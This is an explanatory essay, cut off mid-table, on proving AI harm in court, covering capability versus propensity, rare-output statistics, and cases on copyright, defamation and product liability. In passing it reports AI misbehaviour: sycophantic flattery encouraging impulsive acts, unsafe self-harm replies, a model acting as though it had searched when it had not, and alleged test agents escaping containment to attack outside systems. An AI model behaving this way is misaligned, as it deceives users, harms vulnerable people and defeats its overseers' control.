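# Specific instances and general propensities as proof in disputes over AI harm

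## Four things a claimant may have to prove about an AI system

When someone says that an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm, the dispute is partly about one event and partly about the system in general. The event is a particular output, such as advice, an image, code, or an action like sending a payment. The general question is whether the system can produce outputs of that kind, and how often it does. Courts see the same split in cases about drugs and chemicals, where a claimant may have plenty of evidence about a substance but very little about what it did in one person's body. AI systems add a complication because the same system can answer the same request safely one time and dangerously the next.

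Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller he may take, takes the amount it gives, and suffers liver damage. In a case against the company, he may have to prove up to four things. The first is capability, meaning that the chatbot can recommend a dangerously high dose under some prompt, with some set of tools or after some further training, however rarely it does so. The second is propensity, meaning how often it recommends such doses under stated conditions. The conditions that usually matter are the prompts, settings and product version that users encounter in ordinary use, rather than test conditions. The third is the instance, meaning that the chatbot gave him this dose on an identifiable occasion. The fourth is causation, meaning that the answer led to the damage.

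Researchers who test AI systems distinguish capability from propensity in much the same way. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes the distinction as the difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but regularly fails to produce the best allocation because of a gender or age bias. They define propensity more broadly than frequency, as an underlying trait, such as risk aversion, that a system can have too much or too little of. A court needs to know how often users got the bad dose, and rarely needs a theory of the trait behind it.

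A failed attempt to show a capability is also limited evidence that the system lacks it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it). If a tester never gets the dangerous dose from a chatbot, the chatbot may be safe, or the tester may have put too little effort into elicitation, the field's term for drawing out an output.

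### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software makes a weighted random choice among them, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets developers set the temperature from 0.0 to 1.0, with a default of 1.0. Because each token depends on the text before it, one unlikely choice early in an answer can change everything after it.

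At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same answer. In practice the answer sometimes changes, and Anthropic tells developers to expect this. Willison (2025), on his link blog, quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes the variation to servers processing requests in batches whose size changes with the load. Different hardware also produces slightly different probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these shifts have little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. When an answer depends on a choice between two almost equally probable tokens, identical input can therefore produce different answers.

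Most of the variation that matters in a dispute has larger causes. One is context, since the model's input includes the earlier conversation as well as the last question. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. The chatbot may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. Context can also come from past conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant responded safely 39% better in suicide and self-harm cases, and 52% better in cases of harm to others, when it had summaries of safety-relevant context from earlier chats. Another cause is wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting a query with no intent to trick the model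 could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The company also controls the version of the model and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. Users seldom see either. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how both changed within a few days in April 2025. On April 24 the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. A user who complains about "GPT-4o" in that week could have been using any of three configurations, and the product had already gone through several major updates under the same name.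 *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may also switch to a new version without announcing it.

Rates of misbehaviour vary between model versions and over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive OpenAI models, using another model as the grader. Hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. Rates also drifted from week to week within a single version, so the change of model does not explain all of the variation.

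Tools also make a model's behaviour vary, because what it does after searching the web, running code or editing files depends on what the tool returns. Williams and colleagues tried to predict GPT-5.4's behaviour by having it continue real conversations in a simulated setting. For one fault, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The rate in ordinary use was 35.2 per 100,000. The team attributes most of the error to mismatches between the simulation and the live product, so it matters how closely any test's set-up matched what the claimant was using.

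### Rare outputs and the number of tries

Since outputs vary, a single try says little, and the question becomes how many tries it takes to see a rare output at all. Suppose a harmful output occurs with probability p in each conversation. The chance that one conversation passes without it is 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one occurrence is

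1 − (1 − p)^n

Say the chatbot gives the dangerous dose in 1 of every 100,000 conversations about painkillers. A tester who holds 1,000 such conversations has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public holds 10 million such conversations a month, about 100 people a month will get the dangerous dose.

| Conversations | Expected number of harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
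| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% |

People often misread the row for 100,000. If an output has odds of 1 in 100,000, a tester who makes 100,000 tries still has more than a one-in-three chance of never seeing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 300,000 tries.

A rate of this order is realistic. In the data from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, and mirrored or reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2. Those figures cover replies on every subject. The rates would be higher among conversations that concern self-harm or delusions, so anyone who quotes such a number has to say what it is a fraction of.

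*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *PosteriorBench* (2026) also warns that a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can occur after release. Larger tests reduce this problem but do not remove it. Williams and colleagues note that a failure with odds of 1 in 10 million would probably not appear in a simulation of a million conversations. The chance of seeing it, calculated with the formula, is about 10%.

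An expert who relies on the formula makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that every conversation has the same p, which is false for real users. Jones and colleagues let each query have its own probability, so the chance of at least one occurrence becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They observe that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a tester who sends only short, plainly worded questions may miss. The second assumption is that conversations are independent, but a bad update raises the odds for everyone at once. OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 release generally looked good, but none specifically tracked flattery.

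### What each kind of proof leaves open

Proof that an AI system can produce a harmful answer does not establish how often it does so. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small, openly available, safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of requests. The second figure measures what the model can do, since a request counts towards it even if 9,999 of the 10,000 answers were harmless. A claimant could not use it to argue that the model usually complies.

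Test results can overstate or understate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that drew misbehaviour from earlier models, and GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers about self-harm on 1.3% of them. Williams and colleagues found a rate about 350 times lower in ordinary traffic. For extremist content, the same kind of test recorded 0.0%, yet such content appeared in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies to real users. A claimant who presented the self-harm result as the rate users encounter would greatly overstate it, and a company could not rely on the extremism result to prove that its model cannot produce such material.

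Even a well-measured propensity does not show who received the output. In the painkiller example, the user may be one of the 100 people who received it that month or one of the other 9,999,900. The low rate does not disprove his claim either, since about 100 people a month could truthfully make the same claim.

An authentic log, the stored record of a conversation, is stronger evidence. It proves the instance and also a capability, though only in the limited sense that this version could do what it did in that context. It does not establish how often the fault occurs. The same log could come from a fault that affects one user in ten or one in ten million, and that difference may decide whether the company should have found the fault before release.

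The log also does not prove that the chatbot's answer caused the injury. The user may have ignored the answer and followed a friend's advice, or his liver may already have been failing. To prove causation, the claimant needs evidence about the user as well as the chatbot.

### Standards of proof and the two questions of causation

Most US civil cases use the preponderance of the evidence standard, under which a fact is proved if it is more likely true than not. English courts call much the same test the balance of probabilities.

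A criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally decline to express this standard as a number, but it requires far more than a bare likelihood.

In a civil case, the claimant ordinarily bears the burden of proof and loses on any required fact if the evidence is evenly balanced. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence.

The civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", describes how sure the court must be of a fact, and that fact may be that something happens very rarely. A claimant who needs to show that the chatbot gives dangerous doses in 1 of 100,000 conversations must persuade the court that this rate is probably right, but does not have to show that the chatbot gives them more than half the time.

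Causation divides further, following a distinction that courts drew in toxic torts (suits over injuries from drugs, chemicals and similar exposures). General causation means that an exposure can cause a given kind of injury in people. For the painkiller, it means that a dose of that size can damage a human liver.

Specific causation means that the exposure caused this claimant's injury. The user with liver damage would have to prove that the dose he took on the chatbot's advice caused the damage.

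*Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, defines hazard as a substance's intrinsic ability to cause a toxic effect, and risk as the likelihood of that effect in given circumstances, which also depends on exposure. Capability roughly corresponds to hazard, and propensity to risk. Capability is easily confused with general causation, because both are claims about what "can" happen. Evidence that a chatbot can recommend an overdose shows a capability of the software. General causation is the separate claim that an overdose can injure a person's liver, which pharmacologists established long ago. Where the alleged injury is a delusion that a chatbot's flattery made worse, the claimant cannot rely on settled science in this way, and general causation may be the hardest thing to prove.

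Another difficulty in proving specific causation is that the best studies describe groups. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, from an earlier edition of the same manual, wrote that using such studies to decide the cause of one person's illness is beyond the limits of epidemiology. Courts have to decide it anyway, and have built up a large body of precedent on using probabilities to do so.

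## Deciding which kind of proof the claim requires

Which of the four proofs a claimant needs depends mostly on what he wants from the court and on what the law treats as the wrong. Someone who wants money for an injury has to prove that something happened to him. Someone who wants a court to prevent a future harm has to prove a risk, and a past output helps him only as evidence of that risk. If the wrong lies in the system itself or in how the company built it, the claimant may win without showing that any member of the public received a harmful output.

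### Standing to sue over an output

To sue in a US federal court, a claimant must have standing. This requires showing a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant probably caused it, and that a court order would probably put it right. The claimant must show this separately for each remedy. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked Adolph Lyons unconscious during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court accepted that he could seek damages but not an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show a real and immediate threat that the police would choke him again.

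The claimants in *Doe v. GitHub* could at first show a risk of harm but no instance of it. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, sells Copilot, an AI tool for writing code that it developed with OpenAI. Several programmers, suing under pseudonyms, alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduces code from its training data without the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US statute of 1998, calls these details copyright management information and restricts their removal. In 2023 Judge Jon Tigar, of the federal trial court in northern California, found a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce the programmers' code in future, which was enough for them to seek an injunction. He did not let them seek damages, because they had not identified any occasion when Copilot had reproduced their code.

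The programmers then looked for such occasions. Doe 2 gave Copilot the first few lines of his own code, and it produced the rest with only cosmetic differences. Doe 5 typed in one complete software test and the name of the next, and Copilot produced the second test word for word. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Tigar held that Does 1, 2 and 5 could now seek damages. Does 3 and 4 still had no example, so he permanently dismissed their request for damages, though they could go on seeking an injunction.

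GitHub and OpenAI objected that the three claimants had caused their own injuries. Tigar answered that an injury is no less real when the claimant causes it deliberately. He relied on Supreme Court decisions that had allowed suits by a claimant who deliberately incurred a legal penalty and by a "tester", someone who, for example, asks about housing to find out whether a landlord discriminates. The companies also argued that no real user would type such prompts. "Maybe so", Tigar wrote, but standing for damages does not depend on whether real users would. He added that how much money the claimants should get is a separate question, which could matter a good deal because a programmer who has shown only that he can extract his own code may have lost very little.

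The new examples initially saved the claim for damages but later contributed to the dismissal of the DMCA claim. Tigar read the DMCA provision as covering only identical copies, and the programmers had described their examples as variations or modified formats. They appealed the dismissal.

On September 16, 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote that Copilot does not "remove or alter" information from an existing copy when it writes code, but creates a new work that never contained the information. The court accepted that the programmers had standing, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. On its reading of the statute, though, they would have lost even with a thousand word-for-word outputs or an exact measurement of how often Copilot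 produces them. The court declined to consider their other argument, that the companies broke the law earlier, when they took in the code for training, because the programmers had forfeited it. Their breach of contract claims were not part of the appeal.

A similar argument about training succeeded in New York less than three months later, at least on standing. The news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had stripped authors' names, titles and other copyright details from thousands of articles before training ChatGPT on them. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case that November. *Big ruling*, a post on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduced much of her reasoning. McMahon refused damages because the publishers had not alleged that OpenAI passed copies of the stripped articles to anyone, and she was not convinced that removal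 alone had ever counted as an injury.

McMahon refused an injunction because the risk of future copying was too small. She reasoned that, because ChatGPT had learned from so much text, the likelihood of its plagiarising one of these publishers' articles "seems remote". The publishers had offered an outside firm's statistics on plagiarism by ChatGPT, but the figures described an earlier version, and she held that they did not establish a substantial risk from the current one.

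Her first point is weaker than it looks, because a service that gives an enormous number of answers can still copy something, even if the size of the training data may make copying unlikely in any one answer. Her second point is harder to answer. A measured propensity applies to the version that the expert tested, and companies replace versions faster than courts decide cases.

On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, vacated McMahon's judgment and told the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint. Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own case, explains that the judges relied on how OpenAI allegedly removed the copyright details. Text extraction, the process it used, involved making unauthorised copies of the articles, and unauthorised copying is a long-recognised injury. *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against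 OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the vote was two to one. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented on the ground that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the details had stayed attached. The majority did not decide whether removing the details is an injury in itself or whether OpenAI broke the law.

The two appeals call for different evidence. A claimant who objects to what a model produces needs outputs, or a measured risk of outputs, while one who objects to how a company prepared its training data needs the company's datasets, its extraction software and the testimony of its engineers. What ChatGPT writes today hardly matters to the second claim. In case it needed outputs after all, Raw Story also asked in its appeal for access to evidence of how OpenAI had disseminated Raw Story's articles, according to the list of questions in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI, Inc.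 Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

Other New York judges had already disagreed with McMahon. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reports that Judge Jed Rakoff found standing in a similar suit by the news site The Intercept because he saw the injury as the same kind of property harm that copyright law has always recognised. In April 2025 the Southern District of New York (2025) also found standing for DMCA claims in the wider copyright litigation against OpenAI.

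In privacy cases, too, showing that an AI system could cause harm may not be enough. Inside Class Actions, a law blog, describes a suit over Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The claimants listed kinds of sensitive information that Gemini "could have" accessed but did not identify any personal data that it had accessed. The court held that they had not shown an injury. They could not seek an injunction either, partly because they could remove any future risk by switching the feature off. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* could not remove the risk that way, since other people were using Copilot.

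### Defamation and the company's knowledge that its chatbot errs

A claimant can have an undisputed instance and still lose, as the radio host Mark Walters did. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit unrelated to Walters. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the complaint accused Walters of fraud and of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia that June. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the evidence could not support the claim.

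The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains. In her order, quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), she wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that Riehl admitted he had not believed the accusation.

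Walters also had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. He relied on ChatGPT's general propensity to invent things about people, arguing that OpenAI knew of it and released ChatGPT anyway. Cason rejected this as proof of negligence because it would make a developer liable for every false statement, no matter how much care it had taken. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable developer.

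She also treated Walters as a public figure, who under US law must prove "actual malice" by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Nobody at OpenAI had been aware of the statement about Walters, and knowing that the chatbot can make mistakes does not amount to knowing that this particular statement was false.

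The known error rate therefore helped OpenAI. The company warned users because ChatGPT errs, and the warnings helped persuade the judge that a reasonable reader would not rely on the answer. The ruling comes from a state trial court and binds no other judge, and its facts were unusually good for the defence. A claimant would have a stronger case if, unlike Riehl, the reader had believed the chatbot's false accusation, as an employer might when turning down a job applicant because of it. A claimant would also have better evidence of fault if he had reported the false statement to the company and the chatbot had then repeated it. Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction, and he conceded that the output had caused him no actual loss.

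### Three kinds of product defect

A defamation claim concerns a single statement, but a product liability claim concerns the product, so a general property of the system becomes central. Most US courts recognise three kinds of defect. The usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

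A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. The standard example is a bottle with a hairline crack. The claimant compares the bottle that exploded with what the maker meant to produce, and does not need to know how many other bottles are cracked. Because one bad unit is enough to prove a manufacturing defect, a single instance counts for more here than with any other kind of defect.

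A chatbot does not fit the bottle example well. A user who is told to take a dangerous dose of painkiller usually has the same model as the millions who are told a safe one, and the random choice of words is part of the design. There are exceptions, such as a server that loads a damaged copy of the model. A claimant could also make the bolder argument that the company's published rules for its chatbot are the intended design, so any answer that breaks them departs from it. He would then not have to measure anything. But nearly every bad answer would become a manufacturing defect, much as Walters's argument would have made every false statement negligent, and a court may resist the argument for the same reason.

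A design defect affects every copy of the product. Courts use two main tests for it, sometimes in combination, and the tests require different evidence. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A single log may be strong evidence for the claimant under this test, because few people expect a chatbot to recommend a dose that destroys the liver. The company can reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes and point to its own warnings. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to products and accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience. A court might well decide that a language model's internal safeguards are too technical for jurors to judge that way.

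The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. Under the Restatement the claimant must normally identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning one that would have reduced the foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost to the product's price and usefulness. This calls for a propensity, and usually for more than one. In the painkiller example, the chatbot gave a dangerous dose in 100 out of 10 million conversations a month. Suppose the claimant's expert proposes a filter that would stop 90 of those 100 answers. The court also needs to know how many good answers the filter would block:

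| Harmless answers wrongly blocked | Dangerous doses prevented each month | Harmless answers lost each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | about 100 |

With the first filter, 100,000 people a month would ask about a painkiller and get no answer, and some of them might guess the dose and get it wrong. With the last filter, almost nobody would notice a difference. An expert who reported only the 90 dangerous doses would have left out half the comparison. The claimant also has to show that the filter would probably have stopped the answer he received, since the defect must have caused his injury.

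Sometimes the company has already built the alternative design. A user who claimed that GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 had injured him could propose the earlier version, which OpenAI restored, as the safer design. US federal courts generally do not let a claimant prove a defect by pointing to a repair made after the injury, but the earlier version was in use before the update. He would still need the rates of flattery for both versions to prove that the earlier one was safer in that respect.

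Which side has to produce the numbers depends on the state. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a claimant proves that a product's design caused his injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In states that follow the Restatement more closely, the burden stays with the claimant. The difference matters a good deal in AI cases because the company usually has the records of ordinary use, while the claimant has a few conversations of his own.

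The third kind of defect is a failure to warn. The claimant must show that the product carried a foreseeable risk, that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced it, and that their absence contributed to his injury. He needs evidence of a propensity and of what the company knew, or should have known, at the time. He does not have to propose a different model. He may have to show that he would have acted differently if warned, though some states presume this.

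A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes helped OpenAI against Walters, but it may help less in a case about injury. The man with the painkiller would not learn from it that the chatbot sometimes gets doses badly wrong. A user whom ChatGPT harmed in a long conversation could argue that OpenAI should have warned him that its safeguards were weak in such conversations, and it would then matter when the company learned this.

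All three theories assume that the software is a product. US courts have only begun to decide whether it is, in suits over chatbot injuries, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product.

### When a government sues

A private claimant must show an injury or the threat of one, but a state attorney general who enforces a statute in the state's own courts usually doesn't have to, because he sues on behalf of the public. He can build his case on a general danger and use particular events as evidence of it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and California followed in November, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports.

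California's suit concerns OpenAI's research as well as its products. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke out of an OpenAI testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta, Akers and colleagues allege that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. They allege that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably, yet removed their safeguards for testing and did not monitor them properly. They also accuse the company of misleading the public about its precautions.

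The state relies on California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the rights or safety of the community. Their remedies require both kinds of proof. A court can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law, so the state has to prove particular violations and count them. An order to abate a nuisance is meant to prevent future harm, so the state has to show a continuing danger.

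This is why California does not rest its case on the Hugging Face attack alone. Bonta and colleagues list similar attacks discovered later, including ones on a foreign government's health database and on OpenAI's own computers. They also allege that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state proves this, OpenAI will find it hard to call the Hugging Face attack a freak event.

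The figure of 80 failures doesn't establish a propensity unless we also know how many test runs there were. Eighty in a thousand would suggest that the company often fails to contain its agents, while eighty in a hundred million would suggest that it nearly always succeeds. California has anticipated this objection by saying that OpenAI has refused to give it detailed information about the full set of incidents. Even a low rate might not be a complete defence, because a court may decide that rare failures are a public danger if a single one can do great damage and the company learns of it only when the victim calls.

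The state alleges that the test itself did the harm, because experimental agents without the safeguards that protect real users reached the public internet. This reverses the usual dispute, in which a company objects that a test left out those safeguards. The relevant rate is the one under OpenAI's own testing conditions, so evidence about how well its released products behave would do little to answer the claim.

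### When the model itself is the wrong

In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 11, 2025), a regional court in Munich came close to treating a capability as a wrong in itself. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely as written in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts.

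OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, and the outputs matched them too closely, and at too great a length, for coincidence. The court inferred that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the model's parameters, the numbers that it learns in training, meaning that a user could bring them out again. It concluded that this was itself an infringement, because European and German copyright law protects authors against copying in any form, including copies that people can perceive only with the help of a machine. The German exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI, because it allows copying for analysis, and keeping whole lyrics in the model goes further than that.

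The court found a second infringement in the outputs and held OpenAI responsible for them because simple prompts had produced them. For the first infringement, GEMA needed outputs only as evidence of what the model contained. It did not have to show that any ordinary user had ever asked for the songs, or how often ChatGPT supplied them.

The simple prompts also strengthened that evidence. If a tester types in most of a song and the model completes the last line, that line might just be a good guess. But if the tester types only the title and gets several verses, the words must have come from the model or from something it looked up. The judgment was open to appeal when the court delivered it.

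A week earlier, on November 4, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued the company behind Stable Diffusion, a family of models that generate images from text. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped two of its main claims. It had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the outputs in dispute. That left the argument that the model was an "infringing copy" Stability had brought into the country.

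Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy, but held that a model which has never stored the photographs is not a copy of them. Getty had not claimed that the model stored them, but argued that it was an infringing copy because its training had involved copying. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this question.

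The Munich and London courts applied different statutes and had different evidence. GEMA had outputs that matched the originals, and the Munich court inferred storage from them. In London, storage was not in dispute. A claimant who could make an image model reproduce his photographs on request would bring the London court a case it has not yet decided. Even the Munich court's reasoning, though, would help him only with the works he extracted, because a model may have memorised one work and retained almost nothing of another.

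Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim. Some images from Stable Diffusion carried distorted versions of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock print across their photographs. A trade mark identifies where goods come from, and the law protects it against use in the course of trade in the country where it is registered. Getty therefore had to show, for each version of the model, that at least one real user in the United Kingdom had generated an image with a watermark, not just that the model could produce one.

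Getty's trademark claim succeeded for some of the early versions, known as 1.x and 2.x. It failed for two later ones, SD XL and 1.6, because Getty had no evidence that anyone in the country had produced a watermark with them. Stability also objected that Getty had obtained many of its examples by using captions from its own website as prompts, which few ordinary users would do. In California, Judge Tigar had rejected much the same objection from GitHub. The courts differed because Tigar was deciding whether a programmer could bring a claim at all, while Smith was deciding after a full trial whether Stability had used a sign in dealing with real customers. She described the infringements she found as "historic and extremely limited in scope".

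Getty's difficulty with versions resembles the one McMahon raised against Raw Story's statistics. In both cases the claimant had better evidence about an old version than about a newer one. This is a serious problem for a claimant who wants an injunction, because the court's order will concern the version in use now. It is less of a problem for damages, which require evidence only about the version that caused the harm.

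In the table, a claim for damages over a personal injury also requires proof of causation, whatever else the claimant has to show.

| Claim | Proof required | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Damages over an output, standing in US federal court | An instance that affected this claimant; *Doe v. GitHub* allowed one that he prompted himself | He shows that the system could do it, but has no example of his own (Does 3 and 4) |
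| Private injunction, standing in US federal court | A substantial risk to this claimant from the current system | The statistics describe an earlier version, or he can avoid the risk himself |
| Removal of copyright details before training (US) | How the company copied and processed the works | He argues only from outputs, which in the Ninth Circuit are new works |
| Defamation | An instance that a reader could take as fact, and fault | The reader did not believe it, or he proves only that the company knew its chatbot errs (Walters) |
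| Manufacturing defect | An instance in which the product departed from its intended design | The output came from the same model that every user has |
| Design defect, consumer expectations | A danger that ordinary users would not expect | Users know that chatbots err, or the safeguards are too technical for the test |
| Design defect, risk and utility | The rate of harm, and a reasonable alternative with its own costs | He measures the harm prevented and ignores the good answers lost |
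| Failure to warn | A propensity that the company knew or should have known about | A warning already covered the risk, or would not have changed what he did |
| Public enforcement | Particular violations for penalties; a continuing danger for an order to abate | A count of incidents with no total to compare it with |
| Copyright infringement by the model itself (Munich) | Outputs showing that the model contains the work | The prompt supplied the text, or he accepts that the model stores no copy (Getty) |
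| Trade-mark infringement (England) | A real use in the country, for each version | He has examples from early versions only (Getty) |

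## Securing the record of an output, and what follows when it is missing

A claimant who needs to prove a specific instance usually controls only part of its record. The company holds the fullest version, including the settings used to generate the answer, and may delete it within weeks.

### Preserving and authenticating a conversation

The man who took too much painkiller should save the whole conversation, not just the answer that gave the dose. His earlier messages may show whether he asked a plain question or asked the chatbot to write lines for a reckless doctor in a novel. He should also keep the chat in his account, because the company will find it much harder to call a copy on its own servers a forgery. Most of the other relevant details never appear on his screen.

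| Detail | Who usually has it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | User and company | An earlier message may explain the answer |
| Exact model version | Company; sometimes the user's data export | Tests on another version prove little about this one |
| System prompt and safety filters | Company | The company can change them overnight |
| Memory of earlier chats, and the user's standing instructions | Both, though the user can alter them | They can change an answer without appearing in the chat |
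| Tool calls and results | Company, or the business that built the agent | A web page that the model read may have changed since |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Company, or the developer who set them | They affect how often a rare answer appears |

He can ask the company in writing to keep all of this, giving his account name and the date and time of the chat. In US federal courts, a party must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a lawsuit. A prompt letter makes it hard for the company to claim it did not know. In the European Union, he can also demand a copy of his personal data, including his chats, under data protection law, and the company normally has a month to answer.

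A user who sees a lawyer three months after deleting a chat may be too late to recover it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement, and their July motion quotes OpenAI's explanation to the court that it keeps even chats marked for deletion for 30 days (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

The duty to preserve also binds the claimant. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of secretly deleting evidence of how its staff used OpenAI's models. A user who deletes chats after deciding to sue risks the same accusation.

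Next he must authenticate the record. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, he needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what he says it is. This standard is low, and his own testimony may meet it, but the jury can still disbelieve him. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking a screenshot, and a matching log from the company is the best evidence that he didn't. Without one, he could use a data export or a message he sent a friend that day describing the advice. The hearsay rule should not exclude the chatbot's answer, because he offers it to prove that the chatbot gave it, not that the dose was safe.

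Even an authentic log may need someone to interpret it. News Plaintiffs report that OpenAI told them it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. A claimant may therefore have to question an engineer to find out which field records the model version or whether a filter replaced the original answer.

### What a failed attempt to reproduce an answer shows

Either side may try to get the same answer again. In a fair test, the tester sends the identical conversation to the same version with the same settings, starts afresh each time, and records every attempt. The tester should decide in advance what counts as a match. In a case about a dangerous dose, any answer recommending a dangerous dose should count, while a copyright claim may depend on the exact words.

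Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous dose in 1 of every 100 attempts under these conditions. A tester who makes 100 attempts will never see that answer about 37% of the time, and needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An engineer who tries ten times and reports that the company could not reproduce the answer has shown almost nothing, because ten attempts would all miss it about 90% of the time.

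How far a failure should lower a judge's confidence in a log depends on how rare the answer is. Say that a judge starts out thinking the log is equally likely to be genuine or forged, and that if it is forged, the chatbot would never give this answer. If the tester then fails 100 times, the judge should revise that view as follows:

| Rate of the answer, if the log is genuine | Chance that 100 attempts all fail | New probability that the log is genuine |
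|---|---|---|
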